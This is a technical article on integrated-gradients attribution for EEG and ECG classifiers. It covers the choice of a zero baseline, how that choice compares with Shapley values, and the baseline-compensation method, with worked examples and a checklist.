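# Zero baselines in integrated gradients and the method of baseline compensation

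## Integrated gradients, baselines and Shapley values

Integrated gradients (IG) explains a neural network's output for one input by dividing that output among the input's features. To do this, it compares the input with a reference input called the baseline, which most users set to all zeros. Baseline compensation is a correction for cases where zeros make a poor reference. It was developed and tested on classifiers for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

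A seizure detector takes a few seconds of signal from each electrode (each electrode's signal over time is called a channel) and returns a score for "seizure". A neurologist who sees a high score will want to know which electrodes produced it, because the label is believable if the score came from sharp discharges over one temporal lobe but not if it came from a loose electrode. In *Compensated Integrated Gradients for Reliable Explanation of Electroencephalogram Signal Classification*, Kawai, Tachikawa and colleagues (2022) say that such explanations are useful in medicine because clinicians can check the automatic label against existing medical knowledge.

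Helwan, Henni and Abou-Abbas (2026), in *NOMAD-EEG*, applied IG to their network's seizure logit, the score for the seizure class before it is converted into a probability. They used a flat line at each channel's median as the baseline. The inputs were two five-second segments, one with a seizure and one without, drawn at random from those the network had classified confidently and correctly. The evidence for seizure was concentrated on the sharp, high-amplitude discharges in the seizure segment, and there was almost no such evidence in the normal segment. Helwan and colleagues caution that these results illustrate single decisions and are not a quantitative test of seizure localisation.

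### The formula

Write $F$ for the network, or more exactly for one of its outputs, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ for the input and $x'$ for the baseline. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, in which the $i$-th number is the contribution of $x_i$ to the output relative to the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced IG with this formula for the $i$-th number:

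$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is a point on the straight line from baseline to input. At $\alpha = 0$ it is the baseline, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the input. With a zero baseline, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the same recording at half its amplitude. The partial derivative is the slope of the output at that point when feature $i$ alone increases. Because $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the integral is the average of this slope along the line. The factor in front is the change in feature $i$ from its baseline value to its actual value. Multiplying this change by the average slope gives the feature's score, which is the rise in output attributed to it.

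A high-amplitude discharge lies far from a flat baseline, so the factor in front of the average slope is large for its samples, whatever the network has learned. Some of the concentration of scores on the discharges in the seizure picture would therefore appear even if the average slope were the same at every time point.

*Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) derives the formula step by step from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ grows, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of the slope for that feature times $(x_i - x'_i)$. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in output from baseline to input, $F(x) - F(x')$. Integrating each feature's term separately gives its IG score, so the scores add up to this total change, a property called completeness.

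The slope at the input can miss a feature's contribution because networks saturate. Past a certain point, a stronger signal no longer changes the output, so the slope falls to zero even if the feature accounts for the whole output. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a method that uses only that slope gives $x$ a score of zero. IG with a baseline of 0 averages the slope between 0 and 2. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

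No one solves the integral exactly for a real network. The usual approximation evaluates the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points and takes the mean:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps brought the approximation within 5% in most of their applications, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise comparing the sum of the scores with $F(x) - F(x')$ and increasing the number of steps, $m$, if the two differ by much. For EEG, Helwan and colleagues used 32 steps and Kawai and colleagues used 200. The comparison can only reveal that there are too few steps. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee point out in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) that completeness holds for any baseline, so a perfect match is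 not evidence that the baseline was sensible.

### A worked example

For $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$, the output is 12 at the input $(2, 3)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$, so there are 12 units to divide between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

The line from baseline to input consists of the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The slope for $x_1$ is $2x_1x_2$, which equals $12\alpha^2$ on the line. The average of $\alpha^2$ is 1/3, so the average slope is 4. Feature $x_1$ changes by 2, so its score is $4 \times 2 = 8$. The slope for $x_2$ is $x_1^2$, which equals $4\alpha^2$ on the line and averages 4/3. Feature $x_2$ changes by 3, so its score is $4/3 \times 3 = 4$. The scores sum to 12, as completeness requires.

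The approximate formula with 20 steps gives 8.61 and 4.31, a sum about 7.6% too high. With 32 steps the excess is 4.7%, and with 300 steps 0.5%. (The error comes from evaluating each step at its far end. Evaluating it in the middle brings even the 20-step sum to within 0.1%.)

### Other paths

The straight line is one route among many. A path method is any attribution method that adds up gradients along some path $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input:

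$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, one could first raise $x_1$ from 0 to 2 while $x_2$ stays at 0. The output remains 0, so $x_1$ gets no attribution. Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 3 then increases the output to 12, and $x_2$ gets all of it. In the opposite order, $x_1$ gets all 12. The straight-line path gives 8 to $x_1$ and 4 to $x_2$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state the general rule that the total depends only on the two endpoints, whereas each feature's share depends on the path between them.

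### The properties of IG

The argument for IG is that it satisfies a few axioms, which are properties that a fair division of credit should have. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives short proofs that IG satisfies most of them.

- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero. For such a feature the slope is zero everywhere, and so is its average. An electrode that the network ignores gets no credit.
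- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Derivatives and integrals both behave this way.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however different their layers. IG uses only the gradient of the function, and the gradient does not depend on how someone has built the network.
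- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.
- Completeness: the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that IG is the only path method with the symmetry property, but *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) gives a counterexample, a path method that has the property without always following a straight line. The paper acknowledges that the construction is artificial and sees no reason to abandon the straight line for it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the result by adding a condition, affine scale invariance, which roughly means that a feature's units and zero point should not affect the attributions. Among methods whose paths never reverse direction in any feature, IG is again the only one that satisfies both conditions.

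None of this helps anyone choose a baseline. The first paper on baseline compensation, *Compensated Integrated Gradients to Reliably Interpret EEG Classification* (Tachikawa, Kawai and colleagues, 2018), states that an inappropriate baseline makes IG violate all the axioms. But the proofs that IG satisfies the axioms hold for any baseline $x'$. A poor baseline can instead violate a stricter version of completeness, used in both papers on baseline compensation, which requires the scores to sum to the output $F(x)$ itself. IG meets this requirement only when the output at the baseline is zero.

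### What the baseline should be

Sundararajan and colleagues say that a baseline's score should be near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output and the user can ignore the term $F(x')$. They also say that the baseline should contain no signal.

A low score alone does not make an input a good baseline. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" explains why with an adversarial example, an image with tiny, carefully designed changes that mislead a network. Someone could alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. As a baseline for explaining an elephant picture, it would have a low enough score, but the attributions could then include artefacts of the altered picture. For image networks the paper recommends a black image, and it notes that an image of pure noise also lacks any object. For text it uses an all-zero embedding vector (the embedding is the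 list of numbers that represents a word inside the network). No word has that vector, but training tends to give unimportant words small values, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

A different baseline can give different scores even when the network and the input stay the same. Sarpong and Commey use the function $x_1x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, each feature scores 1/2. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, the first feature stays at 1 throughout, so it scores 0 and the second scores 1. Both results are correct, but they attribute different changes in output, the first from $F(0,0)$ to $F(1,1)$ and the second from $F(1,0)$ to $F(1,1)$.

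"No signal" is harder to define for a recorded signal than for a photograph. A flat line seems the natural choice, and Kawai and colleagues report that most users choose the zero input because they have no formal method for finding a better one. Getnet and colleagues reject it for the electrocardiogram (ECG), the recording of the heart's electrical activity, because no living heart produces a trace of zeros. They use a resting ECG instead. Measurement is needed to determine whether a flat EEG is a neutral input for a given network or one that the network scores in an unusual way.

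### From time points to channels

An EEG recording $X$ and its baseline $X'$ are both indexed by channel $i$ and time $t$. The formula for IG stays the same, with each pair $(i,t)$ as one feature that gets its own score, $\mathrm{IG}_{i,t}$.

One of the datasets that Kawai and colleagues used has one-second recordings from 61 electrodes at 256 samples per second. That makes 15,616 scores for a single recording, when the neurologist's question calls for 61. The remedy is to add up the scores of each channel over time:

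$$A_i = \sum_{t} \mathrm{IG}_{i,t}$$

Adding each channel's attributions over time preserves their total, so the channel scores still sum to $F(X) - F(X')$, and completeness holds for electrodes as well as time points.

Some studies do not sum signed scores. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, explained a depression classifier whose input windows had 19 channels and 400 time points. They averaged the absolute values of the scores over time, which measures how strongly each channel affects the output in either direction. Helwan and colleagues summed only the positive scores, within quarter-second bins.

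The way scores are summed over time can change the ranking of channels. Suppose one channel has scores of +5 and −4 at two time points, and another has +2 and +1. The second channel ranks higher by signed sums (3 to 1), but the first ranks higher if we sum absolute values (9 to 3) or only positive scores (5 to 3). Only the signed sums add up to the change in the output. Baseline compensation adds and subtracts scores channel by channel, so it needs signed sums.

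### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players in a cooperative game. When it is used to explain a network, the features are the players and the output is the payoff. A feature's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it on the output, over all orders in which the features could be added.

Two features can be added in two orders. For $F = x_1^2x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, with absent features set to 0, adding the first feature leaves the output at 0 and adding the second raises it to 12, whichever order is used. Each feature therefore contributes 0 in one order and 12 in the other, and its Shapley value is the average, 6. The two orders correspond to the two cornered paths in the earlier example. IG, which uses the straight line between the same endpoints, gave 8 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$.

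For $n$ features the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the features already there. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Shapley proved that, once $v$ is fixed, no other division has the properties of completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity all at once.

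IG and the Shapley value can therefore give different answers even though they have nearly the same properties. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with input $(1, 3)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. Along the straight line between them, $x_1$ is always the smaller feature, so IG attributes the whole change of 1 to it. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", which seems right because $x_1$ is the bottleneck, but without $x_2$ there would be no output at all. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) discusses common situations in which the two methods agree and others in which they differ. For instance, they agree when they use the same reference values and the function is a sum of single-feature terms, because each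 feature's contribution then does not depend on the others.

The Shapley value is also hard to compute exactly, because the calculation requires the output for every subset of features. Even with each channel as a single feature, 22 channels have about 4.2 million subsets, and 61 channels have more than $2 \times 10^{18}$. In practice, people estimate the value from random orders of the features, which is called Shapley sampling.

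A network with 22 input channels cannot run on 21, so an "absent" channel must be given a replacement value. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, distinguish several rules for choosing that value. One can take it from a single fixed baseline, as IG does, or draw the baseline at random from a distribution and average the results. Sarpong and Commey add the conditional rule, which fills in absent features with values that are likely given the present ones. The choice of rule affects the scores as much as the choice of baseline does in IG. The table shows this for $x_1^2x_2$ at $(2, 3)$.

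| Method | Reference values | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | (0, 0) | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| IG | (1, 2) | 7.67 | 2.33 | 10 |
| Shapley | (0, 0) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Shapley | (1, 2) | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Shapley | (0, 0) or (1, 2), with equal chance | 6.75 | 4.25 | 11 |

The last row is a small example of Shapley sampling with background data, the recordings from which the method draws values for absent features. The row's sum is the output, 12, minus the average output over the background data, which is 1. Kawai and colleagues write that Shapley sampling does not require a baseline. The user doesn't have to choose a single baseline, but still has to choose the background data, which serve the same purpose.

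### The origin of baseline compensation

Tachikawa and colleagues at Osaka University proposed baseline compensation in 2018, and Kawai and colleagues published a fuller account in 2022. The group had already used Shapley sampling to explain EEG classifications and found that it took an enormous amount of computation for inputs of that size. IG took little computation, but its results depended on a baseline that nobody knew how to choose. Baseline compensation uses Shapley sampling only once. One computes both attributions for a single recording, takes the difference for each channel (the offset), and adds it to the IG scores of all the other recordings. The group claims that this gives attributions about as good as those of Shapley sampling, with a small fraction of the computation and from any starting baseline. They make this claim in full only for networks that process every channel separately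 with the same filters and combine the channels in a final linear layer.

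## Checking whether zero is a suitable baseline

Most people who apply IG to recorded signals still use zeros. The attribution library Captum uses a zero baseline unless the user supplies another. Plagwitz, Bickmann and colleagues (2026) kept this default when they explained ECG classifiers in *The Rlign algorithm for enhanced electrocardiogram analysis through heart rate–corrected ECG alignment*. *CardioLoom* (2026), a paper on a general-purpose ECG model, also uses an all-zero ECG as the reference. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, describe zero as the typical choice for time series.

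The reasons given for using a zero baseline do not always match the data. In *Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram*, Sandhu, Koenig and colleagues (2026) explain the predictions of a network that assigns each 30-second stretch of EEG to a sleep stage. They call a zero baseline standard for EEG because a flat signal represents the absence of neural activity. But their preprocessing subtracts the mean of each subject's recording, so zero corresponds to the subject's mean EEG level and not to a missing signal, as they note when describing a related method with the same baseline.

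A zero baseline can fail in four ways, and a user can test for each with a few extra runs of the network.

### Zero depends on the units

The meaning of an all-zero input depends on how the data is encoded, just as zero degrees is a different temperature in Celsius than in Fahrenheit.

Suppose a single neuron outputs $2x + b$, where the bias $b$ is initially 0. At $x = 3$ the output is 6, and IG with a zero baseline gives $x$ a score of 6. If the same signal is measured on a scale that reads 10 higher, the input becomes 13. Lowering the bias by $2 \times 10$, to −20, restores the output, since $26 - 20 = 6$. The neuron then gives every signal the same output as before, and its slope is still 2, but the IG score is now $(13 - 0) \times 2 = 26$. Completeness still holds, because the output at zero is now −20, and $6 - (-20) = 26$.

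Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that the same trick works on a whole network. When a constant $m$ is added to the data, changing the bias of each first-layer neuron from $b$ to $b - w^{T}m$, where $w$ holds that neuron's weights, gives all later layers the same inputs as before. Kindermans and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give the same result for both networks, a requirement they call input invariance.

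Their experiment used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, white on black. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons on pixels coded from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network for the same digits coded from −1 to 0, keeping the weights and correcting the biases. The two networks compute the same function of the picture, so both were 98.3% accurate. But with a zero baseline, IG produced different maps for them. In the first coding, an all-zero image is black, so the black background scores zero and only the strokes can receive credit. In the second, an all-zero image is white, so the white strokes score zero and the credit goes to the background.

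A baseline filled with the smallest pixel value in the dataset passed the test. That value moves from 0 to −1 along with the data, so the difference between image and baseline stays the same. Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard image to every digit and corrected the biases again. Every IG baseline they tested failed, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. This shift varied from pixel to pixel, so a uniform baseline could not match it. In a last experiment, they used the gradient at one chosen digit to calculate a shift that made IG display a hand-drawn cat as the explanation for that digit.

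In the second coding, a zero image is white, and a comparison with white should differ from a comparison with black. If the user shifts the baseline with the data, IG gives identical maps under any constant shift, including the checkerboard. In the neuron example, the old zero becomes 10, and $(13 - 10) \times 2$ is again 6. The experiment therefore counts against using zeros regardless of the coding, but not against IG's formula.

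Using a zero baseline without checking it does more harm with audio, text or EEG data than with images, because errors are harder to notice. A cat in the explanation of a digit is easy to spot, but Kindermans and colleagues doubt that people would catch a similar error in audio or text, where they cannot inspect the result by eye. Errors in an EEG map are almost as hard to catch, since few people know what a correct map should look like.

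The test is to convert zero back into the units of the recording. If preprocessing subtracts a number $\mu$ and divides by $\sigma$, an input of 0 stands for a recorded value of $\mu$. The table gives the result for some common kinds of preprocessing.

| Preprocessing | What an input of zero stands for |
|---|---|
| None (EEG in microvolts) | No voltage between the electrode and the reference electrode |
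| Subtracting the average of all electrodes at each instant | The electrode is at the average voltage of the scalp |
| Subtracting the mean of the subject's recording (Sandhu and colleagues) | The subject's mean level |
| Standardising each channel with the mean and variance of the training data (Šarčević and Frid) | The channel's mean over the training data |
| Standardising each window separately | The mean of that window |

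### What a flat line means physically

An EEG amplifier measures the voltage difference between two electrodes, so one channel can be flat while the brain is active. For example, conductive gel may have run between the electrodes and connected them, giving both the same voltage. If all channels are flat, either the equipment has failed or the brain has no measurable activity, as in very deep anaesthesia or brain death.

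A flat ECG means a detached lead or a heart without electrical activity. Neither is a neutral starting point for explaining why a network has detected, say, an old heart attack. Getnet and colleagues point out that cardiologists diagnose by looking for differences from a normal heartbeat, such as a missing P wave (the small bump before the main spike) or an inverted T wave (the broader bump after it). IG with a zero baseline instead compares the ECG with a flat line, which has neither wave.

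### Values of zero always score zero

A missing P wave leaves a nearly flat stretch in the ECG. With a zero baseline, IG gives this stretch a score near zero even if its flatness led the network to its diagnosis. This happens because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, which is 0 whenever the input and the baseline are both 0. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) describes the same effect in photographs, where IG with a black baseline mostly fails to highlight dark objects.

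The effect is hard to avoid in waves because they cross zero twice per cycle. The alpha rhythm of a relaxed, awake person, at about 10 cycles per second, has about 20 zero crossings per second. In a pure sine wave, 6% of the samples have an absolute value below a tenth of the peak. These samples get almost no credit, however steep the output's slope is there. A map of a steady rhythm therefore has regular gaps that look like a finding about the network. If the network relies on the timing of the crossings, the map is blank at the points the network uses.

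Summing over time hides the gaps in channels that also have many samples far from zero, but it does not help with a channel that is quiet throughout. Suppose a model detects damage to one side of the brain by subtracting the amplitude on the right from the amplitude on the left. A healthy person has an amplitude of 4 on both sides. A patient has 4 on the left and 0 on the right, so the output is 4. With a zero baseline, the left side gets a score of 4 and the silent right side gets 0. With the healthy person's recording as the baseline, the left side gets 0 and the right side gets 4, which is what a neurologist would want. The model outputs 0 at both baselines, so its output alone is no reason to prefer either one.

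A test for this fault is to replace the stretches or channels whose values are close to zero with data from other recordings. If the output changes, the low scores do not mean that the network ignores these parts of the signal. Replacing single samples would create jumps that no real recording contains, so it is better to replace whole stretches.

The factor $x_i - x'_i$ also makes it harder to show that zero works well. Sandhu and colleagues compared the maps from five attribution methods with the moment-by-moment strength of the brain rhythm that defines each sleep stage. On their main dataset of healthy sleepers, IG had the highest correlation for every stage, with a maximum of 0.29 for deep sleep, which has large, slow waves. The plain gradient, which is not multiplied by the signal, reached 0.005 for deep sleep. But because IG's scores include the signal's amplitude as a factor, they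 will tend to correlate with a measure based on amplitude. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for part of the correlation, and they plan to compare IG with trivial attributions as a control. Without that comparison, the result is weak evidence for the zero baseline.

### The output at zero may not be neutral

A flat line at zero is typical in the sense that it is the average of many waves whose peaks fall at different times, because the peaks and troughs cancel. But its power, the mean of the squared values, is 0, which is the lowest possible and less than that of any real recording, so a flat line is an extreme input for a network that responds to power.

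Standardising the data does not help. It gives the values a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so their average power is 1, while the power of the flat line is still 0. Each window in Šarčević and Frid has 7,600 values. If every value has a variance of 1, the typical distance between a window and the all-zero input is $\sqrt{7600}$, or about 87. There are therefore no data near the all-zero input, even though it is the mean of the data.

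Using the average recording as the baseline does not solve the problem either. *Uncovering EEG Patterns Consistently Associated with Cybersickness Discomfort* (2025), a study of people who feel ill in virtual reality, used the average over all the training data. Because of normalisation, this average was close to zero, so it was almost the same as a zero baseline.

Suppose the data are standardised and the score for "awake" is 3 minus the power of the signal. A recording of average power scores $3 - 1 = 2$, while the flat line scores 3, which is higher than any real recording. By completeness, the attributions of the average recording must sum to $2 - 3 = -1$. The map therefore contains evidence against "awake", even though the score depends only on power and the recording's power is average.

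The fault comes from the network's nonlinearity, and training does not control the output for an input that never occurs. In a linear model the fault does not arise, because the output at the mean of the data equals the mean of the outputs.

The basic test is to run the network on the zero input and compare the result with its outputs for a few hundred recordings. For a classifier, it is best to compare probabilities or differences between logits. A single logit of 0 has no fixed meaning, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, a difference of 0 always means a probability of one half. *CardioLoom* applies IG to such a difference, the logit for the diagnosis minus the logit for its absence.

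"Neutral" can mean that the network gives the classes equal probability, or that the output equals its average over the recordings. If seizures are rare, the average output for "seizure" is far below one half, and no baseline can be neutral in both senses. A user who wants to compare IG with Shapley sampling needs a baseline that is neutral in the second sense, because Shapley scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over the background data.

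Checking whether a network is undecided at zero requires looking at its class probabilities, because its accuracy cannot show this. Franz, Duthé and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection Based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements*, trained networks to recognise six states of a beam, most of them differing in the depth of a saw cut. They replaced all test inputs with zeros, found an accuracy of 16.7%, and describe this as indistinguishable from random guessing. But these inputs are identical, so a network must assign them to the same class. With six equally frequent classes, it will be right one time in six, even if it gives that class a probability of 99%.

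The output at zero can be neutral even when the scores for individual channels are wrong. Suppose the output is a sum of one term per channel, and at zero the first term is +5 and the second is −5. The output at zero is then 0, but compared with a reference at which both terms are 0, IG's score for the first channel is 5 too low in every recording and its score for the second is 5 too high. To check a channel, one can replace it with zeros in many recordings and average the outputs, then do the same using that channel from other, randomly chosen recordings. If the two averages differ, zero is not neutral for that channel. Baseline compensation is designed to remove this kind of error.

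### The path may leave the data

With a zero baseline, the points on IG's path are copies of the recording at lower amplitude. The point at $\alpha = 0.5$ has a quarter of the recording's power, and the point at $\alpha = 0.1$ has a hundredth. For a recording of average power, the first half of the path therefore consists of signals with less than a quarter of the average power. If the training data contain few such signals, the network has not learned how to respond to them, and its gradients there may mean little.

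The problem is worst when the user standardises each window separately. Every training window then has a power of exactly 1, while every point on the path except the recording itself has a lower power. All but one of the gradients that IG averages therefore come from inputs unlike any in the training data.

Jang and colleagues add that scaling a signal does not change its shape. A spike followed by a slow wave, a common sign of epilepsy, is still a spike followed by a slow wave at a tenth of its amplitude. The path from zero therefore never includes a signal with only one part of the pattern, although testing one would be a natural way to find out whether the network needs both parts. Their method, TIMING, keeps randomly chosen segments at full strength while scaling down the rest.

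Their results suggest that the damage is limited, at least on some data. In one experiment, a network predicted deaths in intensive care from patients' records over time. Jang and colleagues removed the 50 highest-scoring points one after another and added up the changes in the output, so a higher total indicates better scores. IG with a zero baseline reached 0.342, with an uncertainty of about 0.02. This was nearly as good as the 0.366 reached by TIMING, the version of IG that avoids scaling the whole signal, and much better than the 0.204 reached by the best of three other recent methods.

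By completeness, the attributions collected between the baseline and the point $\alpha X$ add up to $F(\alpha X) - F(0)$, so a plot of $F(\alpha X)$ against $\alpha$ shows which part of the path they come from. For the saturating function in the previous section, with an input of 2, the whole score came from the first half of the path. If a network's output changes mostly at amplitudes below those in the training data, the attributions depend mainly on inputs that the network has not learned to handle.

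An input can pass the usual check on the sum of its scores even when most of its path from the zero baseline lies far from the data. The CardioLoom researchers used this check, keeping an example only if its scores summed to within 15% of the change in output between the zero ECG and the real one.

### Comparisons with other baselines

The four faults show that zero can be a poor baseline, but not how often it is one in practice. Most direct comparisons use photographs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three baselines for IG on 500 images using the DiffID measure, where higher is better. A zero image scored 0.156, an image of the average colour 0.272 and a blurred copy of the input 0.304. Goh and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 images with noise and measured how quickly the output fell, with lower scores being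 better. The zero baseline scored 23.6 on one network and 22.9 on another, while random noise scored 21.5 and 21.1. They caution that an image of noise is as foreign to the network as a black one.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares twelve baselines and reports more mixed results, concluding that the baselines' effects depend on the network and are not systematic. For the network EVA-02, zero was the worst of the twelve on a measure called AIC, at 0.891, but the best baseline reached only 0.913. On a test that deletes the most important pixels, zero was third best and scored almost as well as the best baseline. The best baseline on AIC, an image with its patches shuffled, was the worst on deletion. So zero is often a weak choice for photographs, but how much worse it is than other baselines, and sometimes whether it is worse at all, depends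 on the network and the measure.

Šarčević and Frid compared two baselines on EEG, running IG with 100 steps per window on 4,000 windows that their depression classifier had labelled correctly. One baseline was zero, and the other was random noise with the mean and variance of the training data, which has realistic power but none of the temporal structure of EEG. They report that the two baselines ranked the channels similarly in all five rounds of cross-validation, but they give the values only in a graph. Their results section calls the second baseline "subject-specific local baselines", so it is unclear which comparison the graph shows.

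If the comparison was with noise, a baseline with normal power led to the same important channels as a flat line, which has no power. This is encouraging, because it means the flat line's lack of power did not distort the ranking much. But the ranking came from absolute scores averaged over time, windows, subjects and rounds. Two baselines can agree on this average and still give different explanations for a single patient, and clinicians need explanations for single patients.

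Šarčević and Frid also used DeepSHAP, an approximation to the Shapley value, with 40 training windows as the background data. Its channel rankings agreed poorly with those of the other methods, including IG, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.44. Permutation importance, which also relies on real EEG because it swaps each channel with the same channel from other windows, had a correlation of 0.89 with IG. The disagreement is therefore more likely to come from the way DeepSHAP passes scores back through the network than from its use of real EEG instead of a zero baseline.

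The study by Franz and colleagues is more informative about what a choice of baseline means. They mounted a wing section on a beam in a wind tunnel and recorded the pressure on its surface with 37 working sensors. They chose zero as the baseline because a pressure coefficient of 0 means ambient pressure, with no wind load and no vibration. They compared it with two baselines made from the window being explained, one that removes each sensor's mean and one that keeps only the mean.

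With the first two baselines, IG concentrated the scores on the same sensors near the front edge of the wing, especially numbers 14 to 16. With the third, the scores were scattered in time and much smaller. The summed scores of single sensors lay mainly between −0.5 and 0.5, compared with roughly −2 to 2 for the other two. Completeness explains the difference, because a baseline that already contains the sensors' means leaves only the effect of the fluctuations to divide up, and that effect was small. Given only the means, the existing networks still recognised 50% and 62% of the test windows for two angles of the wing. A new, simpler network trained on the means alone reached 86.5% and 83.7%, whereas networks trained on the fluctuations alone reached 47.4% and 34.8%.

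None of the three maps is the correct one. The third shows what the fluctuations add once the means are known, and the map with the zero baseline would show what distinguishes the window from ambient pressure if zero were ambient pressure. But preprocessing can change what a physically sensible baseline represents, and Franz and colleagues standardise each window before it reaches the network. If they set the baseline to zero after this step, it represents the window's mean pressure rather than ambient pressure. They probably did, because a constant window has a standard deviation of 0 and cannot be standardised.

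### Zero as a baseline for activations

Some researchers use IG inside a network to find out how much each value in one layer (an activation) contributes to the values in a later layer. *Interpretability*, by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommends IG for this purpose but says that Apollo does not yet have a principled way to choose the baseline. A zero baseline in one layer does not always lead to a zero baseline in the next, because some activation functions do not turn zero into zero. The sigmoid function, for example, turns it into 0.5. Using the average activation over a dataset causes a similar problem. If an activation is −1 for half of the inputs and 1 for the other half, its average is 0. A layer that sets negative values to 0 then outputs 0 for the average input, but its average output is 0.5. In both cases, the scores for one layer do not add up to the values that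 the next layer's analysis starts from. One reader objected in the comments that the derivative at the baseline, whether zero or the mean, should not matter.

### A checklist for the zero baseline

1. Convert the zero input back into the units of the sensor and name the physical state it stands for. Do this again after every change in preprocessing.
2. Find channels and stretches with values close to zero and replace them with data from other recordings. If the output changes, do not read their low scores as a sign that they are irrelevant.
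3. Compare the network's output at zero with its average output. Then replace one channel at a time, first with zeros and then with data from other recordings, and compare the average outputs.
4. Plot $F(\alpha X)$ against $\alpha$ for several recordings, and mark the lowest amplitude that occurs in the training data.
5. Repeat the attribution with at least one other baseline, and compare the results for single recordings as well as for the average.

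Zero is an acceptable baseline if it meets four conditions. It should represent a state with which the user wants to compare the recording. Replacing the near-zero parts of the signal should hardly affect the output. The output at zero should be close to neutral, both for each channel and in total. Finally, most of the change in output should occur at amplitudes found in the data. The last two conditions cause no difficulty for a linear model with standardised inputs, because its output at zero is the average output and its gradient is the same everywhere on the path. If a network fails only the third condition, it may be possible to keep the zero baseline and correct the scores afterwards.

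## Estimating the offset and correcting the attributions

Baseline compensation assumes that an unsuitable baseline makes each channel's score too high or too low by the same amount in every recording. If so, one can measure each channel's error on a single recording and subtract it from that channel's score in all the others.

### The procedure

Tachikawa and colleagues and Kawai and colleagues use the same procedure:

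1. Train the network, keep its weights fixed from then on, and choose the output to explain, usually the logit of one class.
2. Pick one recording, or a few, as reference recordings.
3. Estimate the Shapley value of every channel in these recordings by Shapley sampling. The result is the reference attribution.
4. Compute IG for the same recordings with the chosen baseline, usually zero, and sum the scores of each channel over time.
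5. Subtract the IG scores from the reference attribution, channel by channel. The difference is the offset.
6. Compute IG for every other recording with the same baseline, and add the offset.

Write $A_i(X)$ for the summed IG score of channel $i$ in recording $X$, and $\hat\phi_i(X)$ for the Shapley estimate. With reference recordings $R_1, \dots, R_K$, the offset $D_i$ and the corrected score $A_i^{c}$ are

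$$D_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\hat\phi_i(R_k) - A_i(R_k)\big], \qquad A_i^{c}(X) = A_i(X) + D_i$$

Neither paper specifies how to combine several reference recordings. The mean is the natural choice.

An offset is valid only for the network, output, baseline and background data used to estimate it. A network that distinguishes five sleep stages has five logits, so it needs five offsets. Each run of the network returns every logit, so the same runs can be used for all five Shapley estimates, but IG needs a separate gradient for each logit.

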